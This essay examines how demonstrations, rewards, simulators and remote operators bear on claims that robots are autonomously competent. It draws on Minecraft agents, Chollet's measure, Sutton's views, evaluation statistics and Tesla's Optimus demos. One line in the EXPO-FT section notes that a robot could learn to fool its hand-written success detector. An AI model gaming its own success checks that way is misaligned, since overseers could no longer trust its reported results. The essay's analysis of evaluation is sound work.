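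Partial progress is harder to reward when a robot has to pick up a cup and move it. A designer can reward the robot for bringing its gripper closer to the cup, but the cup doesn't move closer to its destination until the robot grips it.

The other advantage of simulation is the amount of practice it allows. If 4,096 simulated robots run at normal speed for an hour, they collect about 171 days of experience, and their falls damage nothing. But adding copies can't make a hopeless search practical. If the robots shared a record of what they had tried, 4,096 of them could cut the average search in the 20-choice task from 182 days to about an hour, but 12 more choices would bring it back to 182 days. Yin and colleagues also found that learning the whole leg-screwing task took many parallel copies, but they argue that more copies stop helping when they all visit the same narrow range of situations.

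For walking, the reward and the simulator provide the guidance that demonstrations otherwise would. The designer has to score the movement well and model the robot's body accurately enough for the policy to work on a real robot, but doesn't have to know which joint should move when.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

The video game Minecraft has become a test of how far an agent can get without human examples. The player sees a world of blocks from a first-person view. To get a diamond, they have to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone to make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron to make an iron one, and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

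Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which then inferred the actions in about 70,000 hours of online videos. A policy learned to copy those actions and was then trained further on videos of the early game.

Next, the agent practised with rewards for 15 items, from logs to a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues made the list by working backwards through the game's recipes, and gave higher rewards for later items. After about 1.4 million practice runs of 10 minutes each, the agent got diamonds in almost 20% of runs, compared with 15% for people with the same objective.

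With the same rewards but no human play, the agent earned almost no reward. Even when it faces a tree, the agent must attack 60 times in a row to get one log. If it attacks at random half the time, its chance of doing so is 1 in 2^60 per attempt. At three seconds per attempt, it would need about 110 billion years on average.

The agent also needed a penalty for departing from the policy it had copied from human examples. Without that penalty, it learned only to get logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot the later skills before it had a chance to use them.

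*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without any examples of human play. It learns a model that predicts the results of its actions and practises using those predictions. All ten of the trained agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. By the end of training, they found diamonds in 0.4% of games.

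DreamerV3 had a different kind of help, a reward of 1 the first time in each run that it got each of 12 items. The first was a log and the last was a diamond. The others were planks, sticks, a crafting table, cobblestone, a furnace, iron ore, an iron ingot, and pickaxes made of wood, stone and iron. These rewards are still sparse, but they split one very long search into 12 shorter ones. Someone who knew the game had to write the list, which marks out the route like an observation-only demonstration with nearly all of the states left out.

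The researchers also used an easier version of the game:

- Blocks were easier to break, because an agent that chooses actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down.
- The agent could craft an item with a single command instead of dragging ingredients around a menu with the mouse.
- The game held the jump key down for 200 milliseconds, long enough to trigger a jump.
- A run no longer ended when the agent broke diamond ore, which had often happened before it could pick up the diamond.

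The agent also received exact counts of the items it was carrying, along with the image.

These changes made the start of the task much easier. In this version of the game, PPO averaged 5.1 without human play, or roughly five items per run. The close relative of PPO that Baker and colleagues used couldn't reliably get even a log without human play. The two experiments also differed in their rewards and in what the agents could observe, but the easier controls are the most obvious explanation. They don't fully explain DreamerV3's result, since it averaged 9.1 and none of the other algorithms tested in the same version found a diamond.

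The next agent in the series, Dreamer 4, went back to human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play and didn't let it practise in the game. It learned to predict the game from the recordings, copied the players, then practised inside its own predictions. Its rewards covered 20 tasks, which the researchers identified from events in the recordings. In the test, a fixed sequence of prompts led it from one task to the next. It got a diamond in 0.7% of runs, using the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

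| Agent | Human play | Rewards | Easier controls? | Runs with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining | About 70,000 hours of video and 1,962 hours of recorded play | 15 items | No | Almost 20% (10-minute runs) |
| DreamerV3 | None | 12 items | Yes | 0.4% (runs of up to 30 minutes) |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded play | 20 tasks | No | 0.7% (60-minute runs) |

The success rates aren't a fair ranking, because the agents had different controls, time limits and amounts of practice. According to the Dreamer 4 paper, the agent used 100 times less data than Video PreTraining, but that figure counts 270,000 hours of video before filtering. Video PreTraining learned from 70,000 hours, which makes the ratio about 28.

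Video PreTraining used demonstrations and a reward to guide learning. DreamerV3 used no demonstrations and relied on the reward and changes to the game. Dreamer 4 used demonstrations again, both as behaviour to copy and to build the simulator in which it practised. None of the three learned from a single reward for finding a diamond.

### When does search succeed unaided?

Suppose an untrained robot has a probability p of earning the reward in any one run. Its chance of at least one success in N independent runs is

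1 − (1 − p)^N

which reaches 95% when N is about 3/p. With 30-second runs, one real robot can make 2,880 attempts a day, so it can expect a first success within a day if p is at least about 1 in 1,000. With 4,096 simulated robots, p can be as low as 1 in 4 million.

A robot can learn some tasks without a demonstration or other special help, such as driving Smart's simulated car up a hill or turning a pen with the simulated hand that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained. For these tasks, a demonstration mainly saves time.

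If p is too small, the robot has to learn something from its failures. It can do so when partial progress is measurable, as in walking, or when easier goals teach skills that harder ones need, as in pushing a puck. Baker and colleagues similarly say that random exploration works if there are few enough states and actions or if rewards are frequent enough. Starting practice near the goal, as OmniReset does, also helps.

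To learn without being shown, a robot also needs a reliable way to detect success, a way to return to the start, and a body and surroundings that can survive thousands of mistakes. A simulator provides all three easily. On a real robot, each may require a person. If there is no good simulation of the task, giving a few minutes of demonstration may be much less work than building one.

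## How much should earlier guidance count against a claim of autonomous competence?

Suppose a robot completes the 20-choice task without error, with nobody touching it, after copying the actions of a person who had already solved it. Its maker calls it autonomous, which could mean that it now acts without help, that it learned without help, or that it worked out the solution itself.

The demonstration has no bearing on whether the robot acts without help today, but it means that the robot didn't learn without help. The maker could still truthfully say that the robot needed one demonstration and nothing else. The demonstration also rules out the claim that the robot worked out the solution, because a person had already made all 20 choices.

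Demonstrations of real tasks rarely contain the whole solution. In *RL Token*, a robot plugging in an Ethernet cable wiggled the connector when it caught, which none of the demonstrations had shown. A demonstration therefore counts against a claim of discovery only for the parts of the behaviour it showed.

Learning without demonstrations doesn't show that a robot became competent on its own either, because its rewards can also guide it. The Minecraft agent that learned without human play was rewarded for obtaining items on a list that led to a diamond, so it worked out how to get each item but not which items to get.

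Some arguments about autonomy would end if both sides said which of these claims they meant. There is also a real disagreement about whether a robot's history should change our opinion of what it can do.

### Judging only what the robot does now

Driving examiners judge how well candidates drive, regardless of how many lessons they have had. We call people competent at surgery, plumbing and chess even though someone taught them, and it would be odd to hold robots to a stricter standard. Gao and colleagues' definition of autonomy fits this view, since it counts human help during operation but not during training.

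Earlier guidance doesn't seem to count against a claim of autonomous competence at the exact task and conditions tested, because two robots with the same body and the same policy will behave the same way, whatever their histories.

Nobody can test every condition. A driving test takes less than an hour, and the licence covers years of driving on roads the examiner has never seen. Examiners can generalise from such a short test because there is a long record of how people who pass go on to drive. A new robot has no such record, and its performance may not carry over in the same way. The single-camera policy described earlier nearly always failed from new views, and its runs from the usual view would have given an observer little reason to expect that.

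Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the older example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. A person who does well on such puzzles probably reasons well about other things, provided they haven't practised for the test. Chollet argues that programmers can look at the puzzles, solve them in the abstract and write the solution into a program. The score then reflects the programmers' ability instead of the program's.

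A robot's present skill is real whatever its history, but that history affects how much we can infer from the skill about situations outside the test.

### Skill relative to priors and experience

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, what it experienced and how far it had to generalise. Skill alone is a poor measure of the learner, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a particular task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

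In a slightly simplified notation, the formula is

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value placed on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the learner to that level, weighted by its probability. The other three terms depend on the length in bits of the shortest program that performs the task well enough, which Chollet calls the solution:

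- P, for priors, is the share of the solution already contained in the learner before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information the learner receives during training, divided by the length of the solution.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the untrained learner with the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

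Suppose two robots reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other needs experience of 0.8, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. Extra built-in knowledge can lower the score in two ways, by raising the priors term P and by reducing the generalisation left to do.

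A demonstration given during training counts as experience. Chollet notes that a course of training can include both teaching and active learning, and that a better one lets a learner show more intelligence. Each puzzle in ARC, Chollet's test of this kind of ability, includes about three worked examples as demonstrations, and the solver has to apply the same idea to a new case. The examples don't invalidate the test because neither the solver nor its developer should have seen the puzzle before.

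Surprisingly, a robot that memorises the sequence for the 20-choice task scores 0 for intelligence under this formula, wherever the sequence came from. The same sequence works in training and in the test, so the generalisation difficulty is 0, and so is the score. This is true of a robot that starts with 12 of the choices programmed in, which has priors of about 12/20 and has to get the other 8/20 from experience. It is also true of a robot that copied all 20 choices, and of one that found them by itself in a million runs.

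The last two robots also have roughly the same experience E, about 20 bits, because the formula measures relevant information rather than effort, and a million failures add almost none. Chollet mentions time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency one could add, and for a real robot they would often matter more than bits.

No one can calculate these quantities for a real robot. Chollet says that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only learners with similar priors that reach the same level of skill. Such a comparison would be hard to arrange between a vision-language-action model trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations and a small network that starts with 20.

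In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, which Chollet's formula measures, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Competence is even further from Chollet's definition. A robot that needed 10,000 demonstrations to learn to tie shoelaces is a poor learner, but it may tie them very well. Chollet's approach is most useful for judging claims that a robot will master the next task, because that depends on how well it learns.

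### Learning only from one's own experience

On a stricter view, an agent shows real ability only in what it has learned from its own experience. Silver and Sutton (2025) come close to this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that an agent can reproduce many human abilities by imitating people, but that imitation alone can't take it beyond what people already know. They suggest that an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and that it would have had to test its ideas against the world to do better.

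Silver and Sutton's argument is about the limits of imitation alone, though. One of their main examples, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They also say in a footnote that experience and human data aren't opposites. A dog learns entirely from experience, but some of that experience is with people. By the same reasoning, when someone drives a robot down a corridor with a joystick, the drive is part of the robot's experience.

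The board game Go offers evidence for both sides. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from records of human games and later beat the world's best players, so starting from human examples doesn't have to limit a program to human skill if it then practices. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat AlphaGo, so human games weren't necessary for Go. But a Go program doesn't have a robot's problem of finding the first reward, because when it plays against itself, one side wins every game, however badly both play.

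Sutton took a firmer position in *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with him from later in 2025. When Patel suggested that children begin by imitating, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them the right movements, and that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error.

Patel replied with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves many steps, including making bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous. No one could work all this out alone. Young hunters have to copy their elders first, and can then make small improvements to pass on. Sutton agreed, but called such learning a small thing on top of the trial and error that people share with other animals.

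In the interview, Sutton objects to language models mainly because imitation gives them no goal, and so no way to find out whether an action was right. In reinforcement learning, Sutton said, people can supply knowledge about what to do because the learner can check it against the reward. A robot can make this check if it practises with a reward after watching demonstrations, but not if it only clones them.

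Sutton's remaining objection is that starting with human knowledge and then learning from experience, though not necessarily bad, has always turned out badly in practice because researchers become attached to the human knowledge. This may be good advice about which methods to develop, but it isn't evidence that a particular robot is incompetent.

Several replies to Sutton defend imitation as a way to get started. Patel argued in the interview that human data lets a model get some answers right, which gives later practice something to build on. In a follow-up episode, quoted on a page about the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which aren't renewable but didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. In a reply reposted by MarketNews, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called training on internet text "our crappy evolution". Animals are born with the results of evolution,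 and Karpathy sees training on text as one way for models to avoid starting reinforcement learning from scratch.

The comparison with evolution is weaker if animals mainly inherit ways of learning. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel said that evolution provides a method for finding knowledge instead of the knowledge itself, and Karpathy agreed that DNA includes learning algorithms. If those algorithms are the main inheritance, a robot trained on thousands of demonstrations has received something different, because the demonstrations can include the solution to the task it will face.

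In a more recent conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He also expects people to start future robots as copies of one that has already learned, and let them continue from there, instead of making them learn from scratch.

Copying is a problem for the strict view that real ability must come from a robot's own experience. If a robot spent a year learning to repair bicycles entirely by its own trial and error and was then copied exactly, the copy would repair the next bicycle as well as the original, though it had never touched one. On the strict view, only the original would have real ability. A defender could reply that the experience still belongs to the robot's "lineage", but it's then hard to explain why a skill copied from another robot's memory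 should count when a skill copied from a person's demonstration doesn't.

Javed, who has founded a company with Sutton, raised a different concern in the same conversation. When developers present learning in simulation as a success, Javed asks how many engineers it took to build the simulator and correct it after real-world tests. The same question applies to OmniReset, which used a simulator instead of human demonstrations. Under a strict standard of learning from one's own experience, the engineers' work on the simulator would have to count as well.

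### Teaching and testing

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, since this program would be simpler than one that simulates an adult's. He attributed an adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience. On this account, teaching is one of the normal sources of ability, and we don't discount what adults can do because they were taught.

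Turing also saw why rewards couldn't do all the teaching. If a teacher can only reward or punish, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In Turing's example, a child has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text and is hit for every wrong guess. Turing concluded that a teacher needs other channels, such as language, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments required. Demonstration is another. If a robot is rewarded only for success, each run gives it at most one bit of information, and usually far less.

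Adults often do part of a task for a child. A parent might hold the back of a bicycle, or start a knot and let the child finish it. Developmental psychologists call this scaffolding. The adult does what the child can't yet manage, and does less as the child improves. The parent's help counts against the claim that the child can ride only while the parent is still holding the bicycle. The human interventions in HIL-SERL similarly decreased as the robot improved.

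Teaching counts against a learner when it includes the answers to the test. If a teacher gives a pupil the exam answers the night before, a perfect score shows only that the pupil has a good memory. Ten years of lessons may be far more help, but they don't raise the same objection. A robot that trains on demonstrations with a cup in one position and then succeeds with the cup in that position is in much the same situation as the pupil who was given the answers, though its score is still useful to a factory where the cup never moves.

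A common objection to machine intelligence, which Turing attributed to Ada Lovelace, is that a machine can only do what people tell it to. Turing responded by comparing a mind to a pile of nuclear fuel. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most minds produce less than one idea in response to an idea from outside, while a few can produce a whole theory. For a robot, the corresponding question is how much new behaviour a demonstration leads to, as well as how much the demonstration contained.

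### Does any learner start from nothing?

If every learner has help, it makes little sense to disqualify a robot for having had some. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) argues that even the programs that seemed to need the least help had some. DeepMind had said that AlphaGo Zero mastered Go "without human knowledge" and started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate.

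Marcus treats an agent's abilities as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a is its built-in algorithms, r the built-in form in which it represents the world, k its built-in knowledge and e its experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. AlphaGo Zero had plenty of each. Its programmers had built in the rules of Go and the structure of the board. They gave it tree search, a method for examining possible moves and replies, and a network design that recognises the same pattern in different places. They also had it make use of the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when someone rotates or reflects the board. This isn't true of chess, so they left it out when they adapted the program to play chess.

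The same breakdown works for Smart and Kaelbling's corridor robot. Its algorithm was Q-learning, its representation of the world was three numbers that the researchers had chosen, its built-in knowledge was the rule for how fast to drive, and its experience included both the example drives and its own practice. Anyone who objects only to the example drives overlooks the help the robot got from the algorithm, the representation and the speed rule.

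Marcus also compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games. The Atari system had no built-in rules and no tree search, and Marcus suspects it would have failed at Go, though DeepMind hadn't published such a test. The comparison suggests that AlphaGo Zero's built-in structure was important, but it doesn't show that every part was necessary. DeepMind's later program MuZero kept the tree search but learned its own model for looking ahead in Go and chess, where AlphaGo Zero had relied on the rules.

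Some built-in structure is unavoidable, because a learner with no assumptions couldn't generalise at all. Under the no free lunch theorem, no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so an algorithm can do well only on problems that suit its assumptions.

This makes it unreasonable to demand that a robot learn without any help, but it doesn't make all help equivalent. A network designed to recognise a pattern anywhere in an image has an advantage on thousands of tasks, but its design contains no information about where a particular plug should go. A recording of someone inserting the plug gives much of the solution to that one task. Built-in help can be just as specific, for instance if a programmer writes the plug's position into the robot's software. How much the help matters seems to depend on how much of the particular solution it contains,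 whether it is a demonstration, a reward, a starting position or a line of code.

### Counting the help in bits

In the 20-choice task, we can measure guidance in bits. Identifying the correct sequence takes 20 bits, and a teacher who gives the robot all 20 actions supplies all of them. If the teacher gives it only 12 actions, the robot has to find the other 8 bits itself, which means searching 256 sequences instead of about a million.

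Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, proposed a general measure of this kind, which they call active information. If p is the chance that a blind search succeeds and q is the chance with help, the active information is

log₂(q / p)

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. Someone who tries eight different combinations has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. If they know that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times higher, so the hint is worth log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A misleading hint lowers the chance of success, so its value is negative.

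The measure gives the expected answers when a teacher supplies actions in the 20-choice task, but some odd ones in other cases:

| Help | Number of runs | Chance of success | Active information, compared with one blind run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0 bits |
| 12 of the actions | 1 | 1 in 256 | 12 bits |
| All 20 actions | 1 | Certain | 20 bits |
| None | 4,096, all different | 1 in 256 | 12 bits |
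| The 20 resulting states, without actions | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0 bits |
| The 20 resulting states, without actions | 21 | Certain | 20 bits |

Giving the robot 4,096 attempts adds exactly as much active information as telling it 12 of the answers. Dembski and Marks point out that repeated attempts add active information, and that one can choose a different baseline. Measured against the same number of blind runs, the extra attempts add nothing, and the observation-only demonstration in the last row is worth 15.6 bits instead of 20. Whether a large practice budget counts as help therefore depends on the baseline.

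Another difficulty, shown by the two rows for the observation-only demonstration, is that there's no correct way to divide the 20 bits between the teacher and the robot. On the first run, the demonstration is useless because the robot hasn't learned which action leads to which state. After testing the actions, it has the whole solution, but the tests would have been just as useless without the demonstration.

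Critics of active information have mostly focused on evolution. Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that some features of living things require an intelligent cause), has used the measure to argue that evolution can't succeed without outside information. In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) replied to a later paper by Dembski, Marks and a third author that uses the same measure.

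Felsenstein and English imagine an organism with a DNA sequence 1,000 letters long. Changing one letter gives 3,000 neighbouring sequences, and the organism moves to the fittest of these if it is fitter than the current one. The target is the single fittest sequence. A blind guess succeeds only if it lands on the target, but an organism that starts at a random sequence also succeeds if it starts at any of the target's neighbours, so one step makes success about 3,001 times as likely. That is 11.6 bits of active information, and no one supplied any of it. They add that ordinary physics makes the search much easier still, because small changes to a living thing usually have small effects.

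The same is true of many robot tasks. If the reward gives credit for a grasp that is nearly right, a robot that has never seen a demonstration can do far better than blind guessing. Active information measures how much better a search does than guessing, not how much help a person gave.

### When the learner goes beyond what it was shown

The counts so far are for a robot that will face the same 20 choices again. Suppose instead that every building has a different layout, but each choice is between two doors and the correct one always has a green light over it. A teacher leads two robots through one building.

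One robot memorises the sequence of 20 lefts and rights. It has taken in 20 bits, but they don't help it in the next building. The other robot considers eight possible rules, such as always choosing the wider door or the one with the green light, and only the green-light rule fits all 20 choices. Picking one rule out of eight takes 3 bits. This robot then makes all 200 choices correctly in ten new buildings, which amounts to 200 bits of active information compared with blind guessing.

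The same demonstration could therefore count as 20 bits, 3 bits or 200 bits. Counting 20 bits assumes the robot only memorised a list, when it actually found the rule. Counting 3 bits is low because someone may have programmed the eight rules, which already excluded most of the possibilities. Counting 200 bits is too high because the teacher never supplied that much information about the new buildings, though the robot didn't discover each of those choices separately, since it applied one rule 200 times.

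Chollet's formula is supposed to reward this kind of generalisation, but it can also fail to do so. If "follow the green light" is the shortest program that succeeds in the first building, the generalisation difficulty is 0, and the robot that found the rule scores no better than the one that memorised the sequence. Chollet accepts that the definition may seem counterintuitive here. He reasons that preparing for an uncertain future usually takes more than the simplest rule that fits the past. That may often be true, but the simplest rule is enough in these buildings.

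The robot that follows the green light had a teacher who showed it every correct door in the first building. A third robot might have found its way through that building without a teacher, by trying sequences of lefts and rights until one worked. It would have a better claim to have learned without help and discovered the solution, but it would have to start its search again in the second building.

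## How can a claim of autonomous competence be tested and reported?

Researchers can test in an afternoon whether a robot now works without help. They have to train it again without demonstrations to find out whether it needed them to learn, and search everything people showed it to find out whether it worked out its own solution.

### Counting successes without help

Before the test, the evaluator should write down what counts as success, what counts as help and how many runs there will be. Definitions of success vary between papers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. One required the hand to hold the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds for a grasp to count as successful, while another accepted half a second in simulation.

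If a person takes over during a run, the run should count as a failure. Resetting the scene between runs is acceptable if the claim is only that the robot can do the task once the scene is set up, but not if the claim is that the robot can work alone all day.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 30 runs out of 30. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that result is p^30. The chance is exactly 5% when

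p = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

If a robot succeeds in all 30 of its test runs, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is 90.5%, because a robot with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end, which lowers the bound to 88.4%. For 20 successes in 20 runs, Gao and colleagues give a two-sided lower bound of 83.2%. A single failure in 30 runs would lower the one-sided bound to about 85%. Showing with one-sided 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure.

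The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Gao and colleagues warn that they may not be, because runs often share a setup and an operator. If someone happened to place the camera well that morning, all 30 runs would have benefited.

It also assumes that the evaluator chose the policy before seeing the results. *SuperSuit* (2026) describes a common practice that breaks this assumption. The researchers tested three saved versions of each policy in 20 runs per task and reported the best one, which they acknowledge biases the results upwards. If the true success rate is 90%, testing three equally good versions instead of one raises the chance that at least one succeeds in all 30 of its runs from about 4% to 12%. The remedy is to pick the best version and then test it again in new runs.

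Stopping the test at a favourable moment causes a similar bias. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a method for comparing two policies. The evaluator can check the results after each run and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without increasing the risk of a wrong conclusion. The method needed up to 70% fewer runs than a test of fixed size, and it distinguished between policies sooner when it scored partial progress instead of only success or failure.

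Many published tests have too few runs to estimate a success rate precisely. Of the 89 papers in Abuelsamen's survey that used a real robot, 19 did not report the number of runs. Among those that reported a number for each condition, the most common was ten. Abuelsamen calculates that estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs in the worst case.

For claims about new objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of runs. If a robot picks up the same unfamiliar cup 100 times, that is evidence about only one new object. Abuelsamen calculates that estimating the success rate to within ten percentage points takes 93 new objects, but half of the 40 papers that gave a number used ten or fewer.

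Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Five camera positions, five wordings of the instruction, five starting positions and five table heights make 625 combinations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore uses the results so far to choose the most informative combination to try next. The researchers checked this approach against more than 700 real runs on each of three tasks.

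### Taking the demonstrations away

Researchers can measure what demonstrations contributed to learning by training the same robot with and without them, keeping everything else the same, and recording how much practice it needs before its first success. Human corrections can also produce that first success, so a complete test needs four training conditions: demonstrations and corrections, demonstrations only, corrections only, and neither.

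Each group needs several training runs, because the time to a first success depends heavily on luck. If a robot has a 1% chance of success on every attempt, there is a 95% chance that its first success comes between the 3rd attempt and the 368th. If the robot fails on all of 300 attempts, the researchers can still report with 95% confidence that its success rate was below about 1%.

Reducing the number of demonstrations step by step gives more information than removing them all. *DynamicManip* (2026) reports success rates for policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations in simulation. These are the 95% confidence intervals for two of its five tasks, based on 100 test runs each:

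| Demonstrations | Picking objects off a moving belt | Blocking a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–4% | 7–20% |
| 10 | 2–11% | 37–56% |
| 50 | 23–41% | 88–97% |
| 200 | 77–91% | 79–92% |

The policy needed more than 50 demonstrations to become reliable on the belt task, while demonstrations beyond 50 brought no clear benefit on the goal task. The researchers also used a program to expand a single demonstration into 200 training episodes. The resulting policy succeeded 73% to 88% of the time on the belt task, about as often as the one trained on 200 demonstrations. It would be true to report that this policy "learned from one demonstration", but that would leave out the program's role in producing the training data.

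### Looking for the strategy in the data

To support a claim of discovery, researchers need to compare what the robot does with everything people showed it, including corrections made during practice. They should also decide in advance how different a strategy must be to count as new. Wiggling a connector when it catches, as the robot in *RL Token* did, is a better candidate for a discovery than pushing it in faster than the teacher, which is an improvement on a demonstrated strategy.

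Xu, Springenberg and colleagues note that large vision-language-action models learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Someone may have wiggled a different plug in one of those demonstrations. The evidence therefore supports the claim that nobody demonstrated the wiggle for that task, but not the broader claim that the model's training data contained no demonstration of it.

Watching 10,000 hours of recordings would take one person about five years of full-time work, but watching a sample isn't enough to rule out wiggling. If reviewers see none in 300 randomly chosen ten-second clips, they can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 1% of clips. But 10,000 hours contain 3.6 million such clips, so nearly 36,000 could still show wiggling.

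Researchers could instead have software search for similar movements and then check the closest matches themselves. They could first hide some known examples in the data to see how many the software finds. If it misses half of them, finding no matches is only weak evidence that the data contains none.

### What the 19.1 minutes leave out

EXPO-FT, which gave a robot perfect scores on eight tasks, needed an average of 19.1 minutes of online robot data per task. Dong and colleagues describe the rest of the help in enough detail to make an itemised account:

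| Kind of help | What the robot received |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The vision-language-action model π0.5 |
| Task demonstrations | 205 in total, from 10 for picking up a cube to 40 for hanging a light bulb on a nail |
| Reward | A hand-written success detector for each task, correct more than 95% of the time |
| Resets | A person after each run of the pool and bulb-hanging tasks, and after some runs of the egg and candy tasks |
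| Corrections | A person with a 3D mouse, often at first and eventually not at all |
| Tuning | Separate settings for each task, such as how much the robot could edit the model's movements |
| Practice | 153 minutes in total, or 19.1 minutes per task |

The biggest gap is the amount of pretraining data, for which Dong and colleagues give no figure. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes π0.5's training data as a mix of recordings from several kinds of robot and material from the web.

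The success detectors also contain knowledge about the tasks. For the flower task, the detector checks that the gripper is in the right area and that no camera can see any of the stem below the mouth of the bottle. In the final test, a person judged success instead, so a robot that had learned to fool the detector wouldn't have received credit.

The 19.1 minutes are a fair measure of how much robot experience it took to turn a moderately good policy into a reliable one. At ten actions a second, the training steps amount to 13 to 33 minutes per task, so the figure is close to the time the robot spent moving. The figure is useful for comparing methods that start from the same model and demonstrations. Some of this experience came from human steering, because the system stores corrections along with the robot's own actions.

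The 19.1-minute figure covers only practice, so it understates how long it takes to teach a robot a new task. If a run lasts 10 seconds and a reset takes 20, that much practice requires about 38 minutes of resets. If each demonstration also takes 20 seconds, recording them adds about 9 minutes per task. These durations are only illustrative, and the totals leave out the time spent writing the detectors, training the networks and setting up the cameras.

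A fairer summary would be that the robot needed about 19 minutes of practice per task after large-scale pretraining and an average of 26 demonstrations, while a person corrected it and often reset the scene. The perfect scores apply to the objects it trained with and to starting positions within marked areas. In the pool task, for example, the black ball always started somewhere along one fixed line.

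### When the operator is out of sight

At a Tesla event in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoid robots walked among the guests and served drinks. According to PC Gamer, chief executive Elon Musk told the audience Tesla wanted to show that "Optimus is not a canned video". The robots were there in person, but people controlled part of what they did.

Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* quotes one robot as telling a guest, "Today, I am assisted by a human." It also cites a report that a Tesla employee with a signalling device stood near each robot. According to Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*, Robert Scoble, a guest who had spoken to an engineer, posted that AI controlled the walking while a person assisted remotely with other things. Xataka On cites a Bloomberg report that people remotely controlled some of the robots'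 capabilities.

The NESS (2024), a sceptics' organisation, points out that Tesla apparently never said outright that the robots were fully autonomous, and that the operators didn't lie when guests asked them. But guests had to ask to find out, and people watching a video had no way to do so. Whether the robots were autonomous also mattered to investors. Xataka On reports that Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thought the robots had relied on human intervention and hadn't shown significant progress.

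Tesla could have avoided the confusion by listing which of the robot's abilities were autonomous. A robot that walks through a crowd by itself is impressive even if a person controls it remotely when it pours drinks.

A year later, in October 2025, Musk was more explicit, writing that Optimus's movements in a martial arts practice video were "AI, not tele-operated" (Fortune, 2025). If that is true, nobody was steering the robot at the time, but someone may have first performed the movements for it to copy. Fortune notes that Tesla has trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets.

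### Autonomy levels and intervention rates

Remote help is harder to judge when a robot works in someone's home every day. The owner may not mind that an operator sometimes takes over, but needs to know how often this happens, how long it lasts, and whether someone is watching the rest of the time.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a framework for describing such mixtures of human and machine control. Its volume of definitions, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), calls an operation autonomous if the system receives a mission and accomplishes it "with or without further human-robot interaction". An operation can therefore be called autonomous even if people helped the system. The level of autonomy describes how independent of people the system is.

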